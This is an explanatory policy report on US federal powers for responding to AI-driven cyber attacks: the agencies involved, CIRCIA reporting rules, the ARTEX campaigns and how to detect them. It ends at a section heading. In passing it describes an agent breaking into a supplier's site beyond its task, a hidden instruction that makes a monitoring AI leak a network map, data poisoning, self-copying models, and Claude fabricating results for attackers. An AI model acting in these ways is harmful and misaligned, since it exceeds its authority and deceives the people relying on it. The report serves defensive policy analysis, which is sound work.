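# Federal cyber incident powers in an AI-driven cyber crisis

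## Which federal powers apply to a cyber attack

A cyber attack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems without their owners' permission. US federal officials respond to serious attacks under statutes, presidential directives and voluntary arrangements, most of which date from between 2014 and 2025. These determine which agency leads, whose networks the government can order fixed, who must report an attack, and what companies can tell officials without fear of a lawsuit.

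Attackers now also use AI agents, which are AI models that take many steps on computers with little or no human direction between them. An AI-driven attack is an intrusion in which AI agents carry out most of the steps, whether or not a person set the goal. Officials responding to one start with the same powers they have for any other intrusion.

### The agencies and the owners

Critical infrastructure comprises 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and water, whose failure would seriously harm the country. Private companies own most of it, so the people who first see a serious attack, and who control the affected machines, usually work for a power company, a bank or a hospital. Several federal bodies then have a role.

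The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the security of federal civilian agencies, meaning the executive branch outside defense and intelligence. It also assists anyone else who accepts its help. CISA has been short of staff. After the White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026, Ferren wrote in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats That Matter Most* that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce. By September it was about to fill hundreds of vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

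The FBI investigates cyber attacks by collecting evidence at the victim's site, trying to identify who was responsible and looking for ways to disrupt them. It leads this work in major cases under *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-41* (2016), the White House order that assigns federal roles in responding to cyber incidents.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence agencies in sharing what they know about the attackers. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency, also has authority over protecting "national security systems", the government networks that carry classified, military or intelligence work. A presidential memorandum of June 12, 2026 widened that authority, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026).

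The National Security Council is the president's forum for security policy. Its committees can order agencies to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary body that coordinates the response to one major incident.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, runs a small White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Ferren reports that Cairncross wants the office to be the government's single point of coordination, and that it seems to have gained authority. PPD-41 gives the office no role because Congress created it in 2021, five years after the directive.

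Each critical infrastructure sector also has a sector agency, the federal agency that works with its companies, such as Treasury for finance, the Department of Energy for energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. In the list attached to PPD-41, Homeland Security is the agency for ten of the 16 sectors, including information technology, and shares two of the ten with another department. There is no AI sector, so companies that train and run advanced models have no agency assigned specifically to AI.

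### Ordering, requiring a report, asking and assisting

Federal officials can respond to a cyber attack by ordering someone to act, requiring someone to report, asking for cooperation, or offering help. People who say "the government should step in" often mean that it should order someone to act, but the government can seldom do that outside its own networks.

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a remote-access program that both the Department of Agriculture and a private water company use. CISA can order the department to disconnect the program immediately. Title 44 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security direct the head of an agency to take "any lawful action" on a system that holds the agency's information, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. CISA issues these orders on the Secretary's behalf.

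CISA has no such power over the water company. The U.S. Code defines a binding operational directive, CISA's standing form of order, as "a compulsory direction to an agency", and a water company isn't an agency. Congress also excluded national security systems from this power, along with military and intelligence agency systems whose compromise would badly damage military or intelligence missions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets separate rules for national security systems.

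CISA cannot yet even require the water company to report the intrusion. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will create that duty for many companies, but only once CISA's rule under it takes effect. The government has historically relied on voluntary cooperation to learn of attacks (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), and for most companies it still does. In November 2026, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The rule will let officials learn of an attack, but it will not give them control over the network where it is happening.

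The remaining federal options are to ask and to assist. CISA can publish a warning, call the water company, urge it to disconnect the program and offer technicians, but the company can decline all of this. PPD-41 likewise says that federal responders will "generally" defer to the victim on telling other affected companies and the public. When the victim is private, the government "typically will not play a role" in managing the effects on its business.

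Some regulators set binding security rules for their own industries, and the FBI can ask a judge for authority to act on private machines. But *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the requirements across sectors as fragmented. Ferren notes that the Trump administration rescinded minimum cybersecurity requirements for telecommunications companies and dropped a rule requiring government contractors to attest to the security of their software.

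Ferren doubts that asking companies to act will be enough, because customers, suppliers and the public bear much of the cost of a breach and companies therefore spend too little on preventing one. That argument applies to the years before an attack. Once intruders are inside, a company has its own strong reasons to remove them and may welcome a call from CISA. But voluntary powers can't guarantee that the company will respond, or that it will agree to shut down a profitable system because of someone else's warning.

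### Three ways AI can enter an attack

The phrase "AI cyber attack" covers at least three situations, and they put different people in front of the responders.

*A person attacks with AI agents.* A criminal gang tells AI agents to steal patient records from a hospital billing company. The agents scan the company's servers, find one without the latest security fix, collect passwords and copy the files. A gang member checks on them twice a day. CSIS expects skilled attackers to do more of this, using swarms of agents to attack targets around the world at once. The government still has people to identify, charge or sanction in this case.

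*An AI agent attacks without being told to.* A retailer asks an agent to find out why a delivery is late. The supplier's tracking page needs a password, so the agent guesses one, gets in and starts reading other customers' orders. The retailer didn't ask for a break-in and may not know about it until the supplier complains. The quickest remedy is to switch the agent off, which the retailer or the AI developer (the company that trains and runs the model) can do but the supplier can't. CSIS wants reviewers to check new models before release for related behaviour, such as a model copying itself onto other servers.

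*An AI system is itself the target.* An electric utility might use an AI system to watch its network for intruders. An attacker hides an instruction in a document that the system will read, and the system follows it and sends out a map of the network. CSIS lists this among the new kinds of attack that defenders have already observed, along with data "poisoning", in which attackers alter data so that a defensive system gives wrong answers. The utility's staff may see nothing broken, because every server may be running normally.

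The hospital and supplier examples are AI-driven attacks. The utility example doesn't have to be one, since a person could write the hidden instruction by hand. Real incidents can also combine these kinds of attack. For example, an attacker might hijack one company's agent and use it to break into another company.

### The main instruments

Few of the main instruments bind anybody outside the federal government.

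| Instrument | Legal source | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-41 | Presidential directive, July 2016 | Federal agencies | Any cyber incident; the lead-agency arrangements need a "significant" one, likely to cause demonstrable harm to national interests | No fixed time to act; agencies must notify one another "rapidly" |
| Emergency directive | Title 44 of the U.S. Code, power added in 2015 | Federal civilian agencies | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a substantial threat to an agency's information security | Each directive sets its own |
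| Binding operational directive | Title 44 of the U.S. Code, power dating from 2014 | Federal civilian agencies | A known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk to federal information or systems | Each directive sets its own |
| CIRCIA | Act of Congress, March 2022; final rule pending | Covered entities, once the rule takes effect | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom |
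| 2015 information-sharing law | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on temporary renewal | Nobody has to share; it shields companies that do | A company's choice to share signs of a cyber threat | None |
| AI playbook | None; a CISA guide of January 2025 | Nobody | An AI-related incident that a company chooses to share | None |

The status of several of these is uncertain at the end of 2026. PPD-41 is still the governing directive, and the White House has published no replacement. But before the strategy came out, the administration was planning to re-examine the directive, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

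More than four and a half years after President Biden signed CIRCIA on March 15, 2022, no company has had to file a report under it. Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 more months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule will apply to "covered entities", the organisations in the 16 sectors that must report. Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* describes this group as broad, and Mascellino says many of the comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10.

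The 2015 information-sharing law is at the most immediate risk of lapsing. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. The protections expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived them only for short periods in temporary funding bills (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The current extension expires on December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Three dozen business groups have pressed for renewal, citing AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026).

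An executive order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI mostly concerns the period before an attack. According to CSIS, it calls for a 30-day review of new frontier models (the most capable ones) before release and begins to make the executive branch a clearinghouse for security guidance.

### Instruments built for human attackers

These instruments were drafted with human attackers in mind, working at human speed for a gang or a government. PPD-41 puts the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker on the grounds that major incidents will often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The AI playbook is a partial exception because its subject is AI, but CISA issued it ten months before the AI developer Anthropic documented attackers coordinating AI agents in a November 2025 report. Three questions therefore need an answer at every step of a response, from recognising the attack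 to reaching private networks.

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting deadline runs only from when the victim reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so an unnoticed intrusion does not trigger it. Mythos, a model that Anthropic revealed in spring 2026, proved able to breach the government's most sensitive classified systems within hours, according to CSIS. CSIS also warns that attackers may move faster than defenders' older processes can handle until AI-based defences are in wide use. A report filed on the third day can still warn the next victim, but it comes too late to help the victim who filed it if the AI agents finished their attack on the first day.

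PPD-41 is organised around "affected entities", the organisations that an incident harms. In the hospital example, that is the billing company. The AI developer whose model the gang rented is neither the victim nor the attacker, but it may hold the best record of what the agents did and may be able to cut them off within minutes. None of the instruments in the table gives CISA the power to order the developer to cut them off.

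The existing definitions often cover AI, though more or less by luck. PPD-41 defines a "cyber incident" as an event on or through a computer network that endangers systems or the information on them. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it covers the retailer's stray agent. Title 44 is harder to apply because it defines information security as protection against "unauthorized" access and use, among other harms. If an agency gave an AI agent a valid login, it could dispute whether the agent's later actions were unauthorised. On the 2015 law, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body through which companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model repeatedly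 to train a copy of it.

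## Recognising that an attack is run by AI

In the hospital example, the billing company's staff would probably learn of the break-in before they learned that AI agents were carrying it out. A login with a stolen password creates the same log entry whether a person or an AI agent uses it. Either way, the staff would first disconnect the affected server and cancel the stolen passwords.

Responders still gain from finding out whether AI is running an attack, mainly because they then know how fast they have to move. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) advises organisations to settle in advance who can cut off an account or a network, because they may soon have only minutes to make decisions they once had time to discuss. A responder who suspects AI agents at two in the morning needs to phone the person with that authority then, rather than wait for the nine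 o'clock meeting.

AI agents can also attack many organisations at once, so finding one victim suggests there are others that don't yet know they've been attacked. If the agents run on a commercial model, its developer may be able to stop them, even when nobody intended an attack, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What an AI developer can see

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a detailed account of such a campaign in November 2025. The attacks targeted about thirty major organisations that September, and only a few succeeded, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-linked group and said the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and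 that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

Claude also made things up. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the model was from 2025, and a response plan written in late 2026 shouldn't count on newer models having the same weakness.

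Anthropic discovered the campaign by noticing suspicious use of its own model. It spent about ten days tracing the activity, closing accounts and notifying affected organisations. Other companies had less evidence to work with. They can check their own systems for the same intruder using technical traces called "indicators of compromise", but SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, lists no internet domains among its indicators for the campaign.

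A developer's usage records can contain the attacker's instructions, the model's replies and details of the account that sent the instructions. In the hospital example, the developer might find the gang's order to steal patient records, and might also find the same account attacking a second billing company that hasn't noticed yet. Neither would appear in the victim's logs. But the developer mostly learns what happened inside the victim's network from the agents' own reports, and Anthropic's case shows that those can be wrong. Somebody has to check the reports against the victim's logs before telling patients that their records were stolen.

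The developer can also misjudge an account's purpose. Security firms use AI to break into their clients' systems, with permission, and find weaknesses before criminals do. The attackers in the Anthropic case claimed to be doing this kind of work. They also split the job into small tasks that each looked harmless.

### What the victim's logs show

The autumn 2026 attacks came to light mostly through the networks under attack. Investigators most often named ARTEX, a tool that directs a team of AI agents through an intrusion, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it publicly earlier that year and said it was for learning, research and authorised security testing.

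A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, an IT management software company, according to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). The attackers had stolen credentials for a ConnectWise backup service, which they could use to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts that customers had already let the service access. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and more than 111,000 failed attempts on October 11 alone, which would take less than forty minutes at that rate.

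The logged activity was too fast for a person to have typed, so it must have been automated. That doesn't prove AI was involved, since simple password-guessing programs have produced floods like this for decades. Nearly 98 percent of the activity got a response that the account was locked, which doesn't suggest a sophisticated attacker.

The order and timing of an intruder's steps may be better evidence of AI than a flood of sign-ins. ARTEX's individual techniques are old, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out, and the novelty is in linking them together and repeating them across many targets. An attack looks more like the work of AI agents if the intruder finds a server, gets in, explores the network and gains an administrator's access without a pause, tries another route whenever one fails, and does this on several systems at once. A skilled team with good scripts might leave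 a similar trail, though, so responders who have only the victim's logs will often be able to conclude only that AI probably ran the attack.

CISA published its own list of signs in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30. CISA uses the term "agentic offensive framework" for a tool, such as ARTEX, that uses AI agents to automate the stages of an intrusion. The alert tells defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity and disabled security tools. It also tells them to check for unusual outgoing traffic, because the frameworks may contact outside services while they break in or copy data.

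All of this depends on the logs surviving. AI agents can erase the evidence of an intrusion in the same run that carries it out, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). A company that keeps its only logs on the affected server may have none left to examine. CISA therefore advises sending logs to a separate, protected system and practising how to preserve copies of disks and memory.

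For now the attacks are fairly easy to spot, because attackers who use these frameworks "trade stealth for speed" (Zorz 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security agrees that sophisticated defenders can detect much of the activity, but expects it to become more targeted and less visible as the technology improves. If that happens, CISA's first sign, the burst of activity, will stop working before the others.

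Microsoft runs the cloud service that many of the victims share, so it could look across their accounts, which a single victim can't do. Greig writes that Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940 because internet addresses from public reports on ConnectWise matched ones in its own investigations. Investigators used this method long before AI, and it helps identify the attacker even if no one can prove that AI agents carried out the attack.

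### When attackers run the model themselves

ARTEX works with any AI model. Attackers who rent a commercial model leave records with its developer, but they can instead download an open-weight model, whose files anyone may copy and run, and install it on their own machines. No AI developer then has an account to close or a history of instructions to search, and the organisation that published the model may not know about the attack.

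The victim's logs still record the break-in, but they won't contain the attackers' instructions or the list of other targets, and they won't be enough to establish how much of the work a person did. If the gang in the hospital example runs its own model, calling the AI developer won't help, so responders have to stop the agents inside the billing company's network or find the gang's server.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security identified servers around the world that were running AI-enabled attack tools. It linked about 46 percent of them to ARTEX, 28 percent to CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent to PentAGI. These figures don't measure how many attacks each tool carried out, and they leave out servers the Centre couldn't find. Still, a connection from a known ARTEX server is probably the clearest evidence of AI that a victim can get without a developer's help.

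The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that ARTEX servers have been targeting Canadian organisations in several sectors for months, but that this kind of targeting does not indicate a compromise. It has not attributed the activity to any group.

ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code on October 8, after the attacks became known. By then people had copied the project more than 12,000 times.

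### The warnings of autumn 2026

Other cases followed Anthropic's. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, counts seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, though the count also includes AI systems that escaped containment. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attackers in September 2026 were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems left reachable from the internet. The victims included energy, water and food businesses.

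Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said in early September that the wave had probably not peaked (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). He said he was seeing an exponential increase in AI use by both governments and criminals.

By November the FBI was circulating a notice about ARTEX, warning that the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). On December 1 the bureau's director, Kash Patel, promoted Countershift, a six-step programme meant to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions more easily (Zurier, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, 2026).

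CISA's alert of November 30 matters most for federal responders because it confirms incidents inside the United States. CISA wrote that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving the frameworks at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations. The alert describes the frameworks as using "super intelligence (SI) agents", but nothing else in it describes superintelligence in the usual sense of a system far more capable than any human.

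According to Greig's December article, Canadian officials had dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged (administrator-level) access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. The figure seems to have come from Microsoft, though, which published it for the group Storm-0940 a few days before the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security used it in its October bulletin to describe the same group.

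The three-hour figure also describes the fast cases, not the average. Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, and it reported the figure for "multiple instances" among the successes. Responders should plan for three hours, but other AI-driven attacks may be slower or faster.

Greig reports that incident response firms, which companies hire to investigate and remove intruders, told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the past month than last year. These figures measure the firms' workload and cover breaches of every kind. Weeks of public warnings may also have led more companies to look for intruders and find them. A rise of that size is still a serious problem for anyone who needs to hire one of these firms.

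### Which incidents involved AI

Dozens of organisations disclosed breaches during the same weeks, but the public evidence supports attributing only some of them to AI.

In one of the clearest cases, a financially motivated criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-3358 began using ARTEX against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

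By November 30, Canadian officials had confirmed a breach of the government's export-permit system but only suspected that AI had played a part in the attacks (eSecurity Planet, *Canada Warns of Service Shutdowns After Suspected AI-Assisted Attacks*, 2026). The next day, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that an AI-aided attack on the government had compromised data (Digital Journal, *Canada PM says data compromised in AI-enabled hack*, 2026).

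| Incident | Public evidence of AI |
|---|---|
| ConnectWise customers and hundreds of other targets, from September | Microsoft says Storm-0940 used ARTEX (Greig) |
| Financial companies, from October | Microsoft says Storm-3358 used ARTEX |
| Several universities in Asia | Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn, another framework (Greig) |
| US aerospace companies | Google says it saw Cairn in the intrusions (Greig) |
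| Unnamed US agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations | CISA confirms the use of frameworks but gives no names or numbers |
| Government of Canada | The prime minister says AI aided the attack (Digital Journal) |
| US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture; CIA; Office of the Director of National Intelligence; federal courts; FBI | None that Greig reports; they disclosed breaches in the same weeks |

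The last row lists the best-known victims, and CISA can direct only some of them. Some of their breaches may be among the federal incidents that CISA confirmed, but its spokesperson would not tell Greig how many agencies the frameworks had affected. Until CISA names the affected agencies, officials can only guess whether the Treasury breach was an AI attack.

Some of the confirmed cases may not count as AI-driven attacks. CISA's wording covers any incident that involved a framework, and an attacker could use one to search for weak servers and then do the rest by hand. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation.

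### Whether anything is new apart from speed and scale

The frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and by more routes. CISA stresses that they do not change the methods attackers use or the vulnerabilities attackers target.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attacks exploit old weaknesses and the AI agents use common, off-the-shelf security software (Faisal, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, 2026). Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others left the attackers with a foothold for later. Bilnoski likewise told Starks that the measures that would have stopped past attacks will stop those of the next 18 months.

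If they are right, the government needs organisations to take the old precautions quickly and doesn't need a new set of defences for AI. The CISA alert refers readers to an existing binding operational directive on which security updates to install first, and recommends stronger login checks and fewer systems open to the internet. Colleen Ferranti, an FBI official who spoke at the same event as Bilnoski, said organisations must now install updates continuously rather than once a quarter.

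So responders also shouldn't wait for proof that an attack is run by AI. They don't need it to repair the systems, and a three-hour intrusion will be over before an AI developer has searched its records. A fast attack on several systems at once is reason enough to use the emergency plan. Responders can find out later who or what ran the attack, unless knowing would let an AI developer cut the attacker off.

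If AI changes only the speed and scale of attacks, that still matters a great deal to the people responding. A federal team that can help five victims a week will fall behind if fifty ask for help, even if all fifty left the same old weakness unfixed.

The phrase also leaves out a change in who can attack. If the FBI is right that ARTEX lets unskilled people run complex operations, a sophisticated attack is now weaker evidence of a skilled attacker. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool. They include the criminal group Storm-3358, two groups with "Typhoon" in their names and two with "Sleet", Microsoft's labels for Chinese and North Korean state groups respectively. The FBI therefore can't tell from the use of ARTEX alone whether a foreign government or criminals are behind an attack.

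Google has described the change in stronger terms. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls machine-speed intrusions a "new paradigm", and it used the term "agentic offensive frameworks" a month before CISA did. In mid-November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". According to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026), Google had found a framework that turned software flaws into working attacks by itself in real intrusions. This work used to take a skilled person. But a company that has already fixed the flaw is safe whether a person or an AI builds the attack, so Google's finding is mostly compatible with CISA's.

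Amazon's report on the Asian universities is harder to reconcile with CISA's description. Greig writes that the attackers allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. But human attackers find zero-days too, and this is only one alleged case, while CISA has handled "numerous" incidents. So CISA's description probably still fits most of what happened in the autumn.

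It may not fit for long. Around December 1 the NCSC published a second post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. The two posts are consistent, because the first covers the autumn's attacks and the second covers what the models are becoming able to do.

If AI agents start finding zero-days regularly, the advice to install updates promptly won't help against them, since no update exists until the maker learns of the flaw and writes one. CISA's other advice would still help, because attackers can't reach a server over the internet if its owner has taken it offline, and a divided network limits how far they can go after breaking into one part.

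## Getting the incident reported

A company that finds AI agents in its network has information the next victim lacks, which it can share by reporting to CISA. Reporting is still voluntary for most companies, but CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, will require it of several hundred thousand organisations once CISA's rule takes effect.

The final text of the rule isn't public yet, so the best guide to it is CISA's April 2024 draft, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). CISA may have changed who must report and what counts as a serious incident, but it can't change the main deadlines or protections, because Congress wrote those into the Act.

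### Who has to report now

Federal civilian agencies must already report incidents to CISA under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. CISA's 2017 notification guidelines give them one hour to report after their security team identifies a possible compromise. If the incident is "major," the agency must also notify Congress within seven days. The CIRCIA draft exempts agencies from filing a second report on the same incident.

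In the example of the flawed remote-access program, the Department of Agriculture would have to report a break-in to CISA within an hour. The water company wouldn't have to report one to CISA, though a regulator or a state law might require it to tell someone else.

CISA encourages every organisation to report unusual activity in the meantime, according to its web page *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*. Mascellino writes that the agency can protect what they submit from public disclosure. The 2015 information-sharing law also legally protects some voluntary sharing.

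On November 9, 2026, CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form. Victims use it to report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider, and to describe what they saw in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA wants the extra detail so that it can connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated, which is useful when the same AI agents may be attacking dozens of organisations. None of the changes that Mascellino describes concerns AI, and CISA didn't announce whether companies will use this form once CIRCIA reporting begins.

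### Which organisations the rule would cover

Under the draft, an organisation in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors is a covered entity if it is larger than the federal small-business limit for its industry or if it meets any of the sector tests, which apply whatever its size. Some of the sector tests have quite low thresholds.

| Type of organisation | Proposed test, regardless of size |
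|---|---|
| Water and wastewater systems | Serves more than 3,300 people |
| Hospitals | Has 100 or more beds, or is a "critical access" hospital |
| State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Has a population of 50,000 or more |
| School districts | Has 1,000 or more students |
| Electricity companies | Already has to report incidents under grid reliability standards or to the Department of Energy |
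| Banks and credit unions | Falls under the listed federal financial regulators |
| Defence contractors | Already has to report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense |
| IT companies | Knowingly supplies IT to the federal government, or sells software with certain sensitive functions, among other tests |

CISA estimated that 316,244 organisations would be covered entities. Defence contractors and subcontractors, numbering 72,000, are the largest group covered by a sector test, according to Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026).

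The hospital billing company whose patient records the gang stole might not have to report. The health tests cover hospitals and the makers of certain medicines and medical devices, but not companies that handle their bills. The billing company would have to report only if it was too big to count as a small business or met some other test, such as supplying IT to the government.

CISA may still change or drop the size test. It asked for views on both options in February 2026, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. At public meetings in June, many companies urged CISA to drop the test, as the lawyers Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*. If CISA did so, the rule could exempt a billing company holding millions of patient records but still cover a water system serving 3,500 people.

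### Which incidents they would report

A covered entity would report only a "substantial" cyber incident. The incident must actually have caused harm, and it must have led to at least one of these results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone stole data, altered it or made systems unusable;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operations, such as a disruption to 911 calls;
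- a disruption of the organisation's ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider, a company that runs IT for others, or a software maker.

Whether a loss is "substantial" depends on its type, volume, impact and duration. CISA wouldn't expect a report if a public website went down for a few minutes. It would normally expect one if an intruder had lasting access to a system, or if a large amount of data was stolen. Even brief access could count if the intruder reached a domain controller, the server that manages logins across a network.

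Blocked phishing emails, failed logins and routine scanning wouldn't normally need to be reported. The draft also excludes security testing that the system's owner asked for, lawful government activity, and threats of disruption that the attacker hasn't carried out. But a company that pays a ransom must report the payment even if the attack was too minor to report.

The theft of patient records would probably qualify as a large data breach. If the gang also locked the billing company's systems and a hospital couldn't operate without them, the hospital would have to report too. CISA gives a very similar example in the draft, with a medical records company instead of a billing company.

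### When the clock starts and what goes in

The 72-hour deadline for an incident and the 24-hour deadline for a ransom payment can overlap.

Suppose the billing company is a covered entity and realises at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has stolen its patient records. Its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it pays a ransom at noon on Tuesday, a separate payment report would be due by noon on Wednesday. The draft would also let the company cover the theft and the payment in one report by Thursday's deadline.

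The reporting deadline would start running even if the company doesn't yet know the cause. CISA would require a report if the company reasonably believes the harm may have come from activity "without lawful authority", so the company can't wait until it has worked out whether a person or an AI agent carried it out.

The report would describe the affected systems, the security flaw and methods the intruders used, the information they accessed, the effect on the business and the company's response so far. It would also include whatever the company has of technical traces, copies of malicious software and identifying details of suspects. A law firm, insurer or incident response firm can file the report, but the company remains responsible.

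Nobody will know all of this on the third day, and the draft requires only the information available by then. The company must then send an update promptly after learning anything substantially new or different, until it notifies CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. If an AI developer calls two weeks later with the instructions the gang gave its agents, the company should include them in an update.

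The company would also have to keep evidence such as logs, copies of computer memory and any messages from the attackers for at least two years after its last required report. But the draft doesn't require a company to create records it doesn't have, so this duty wouldn't help if AI agents erased the only logs before anyone noticed the attack.

### Protections for companies that report

Companies worry that a report to CISA will become evidence against them. Congress addressed much of this worry in *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, a section of the U.S. Code. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a required report, and nobody can use the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and filing one doesn't waive legal privilege. CISA must also remove the victim's identity when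 it shares what it learns with other companies or the public.

A regulator can't use information obtained solely through a report to CISA to punish a company, unless the regulator lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA.

None of this protects the company from the consequences of the breach itself. The billing company's patients could still sue over their stolen records, and their lawyers could still ask for the server logs. But the report should add little to the legal risk the company already has.

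### What happens if a company stays silent

CISA may learn about an unreported incident from the news, another agency or its own analysis. The U.S. Code sets out the steps CISA can then take.

CISA's director first asks the company for information. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand the information over. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

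Under the draft, a company would have seven days to appeal the subpoena to the director. Information that CISA gets by subpoena lacks the protections given to reports, and CISA can pass it to prosecutors or regulators. An answer to the first request is still protected, so a company that missed the deadline has a good reason to give one.

Federal contractors have more to lose by failing to report, since CISA must refer any failure that might justify barring a company from government work. Lying in a report is a crime. State and local governments that fail to report, however, are exempt from the requests and subpoenas.

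These powers may help CISA reconstruct an attack, but they are of little use during one. CISA has to suspect an incident before it can ask about it, and then wait three days before it can compel an answer.

### Whether the deadlines suit AI-driven attacks

A company could legally file its report three days after noticing intruders who needed less than three hours to gain administrator access.

Only Congress could shorten the deadline for reporting a cyber incident to CISA. The U.S. Code bars the agency's director from requiring a report any earlier than 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident has occurred.

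Once a report arrives, CISA must review it immediately and, if it points to a continuing threat, quickly send out anonymised warnings. But CISA has up to 24 hours to pass the report to the relevant sector agencies, so the Department of Energy could receive a utility's report four days after the utility discovered the attack, even if the utility and CISA both met their legal deadlines.

A shorter deadline could also slow the response to the attack. In a small water utility, the person filling in the form may be the person who should be disconnecting the server. A sensible arrangement would be a quick call or a few lines to CISA in the first hour and the full report later. Companies can already do this voluntarily, and those that see signs of AI agents should, because other organisations may be under attack at the same time.

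### Whether CISA would learn that AI was involved

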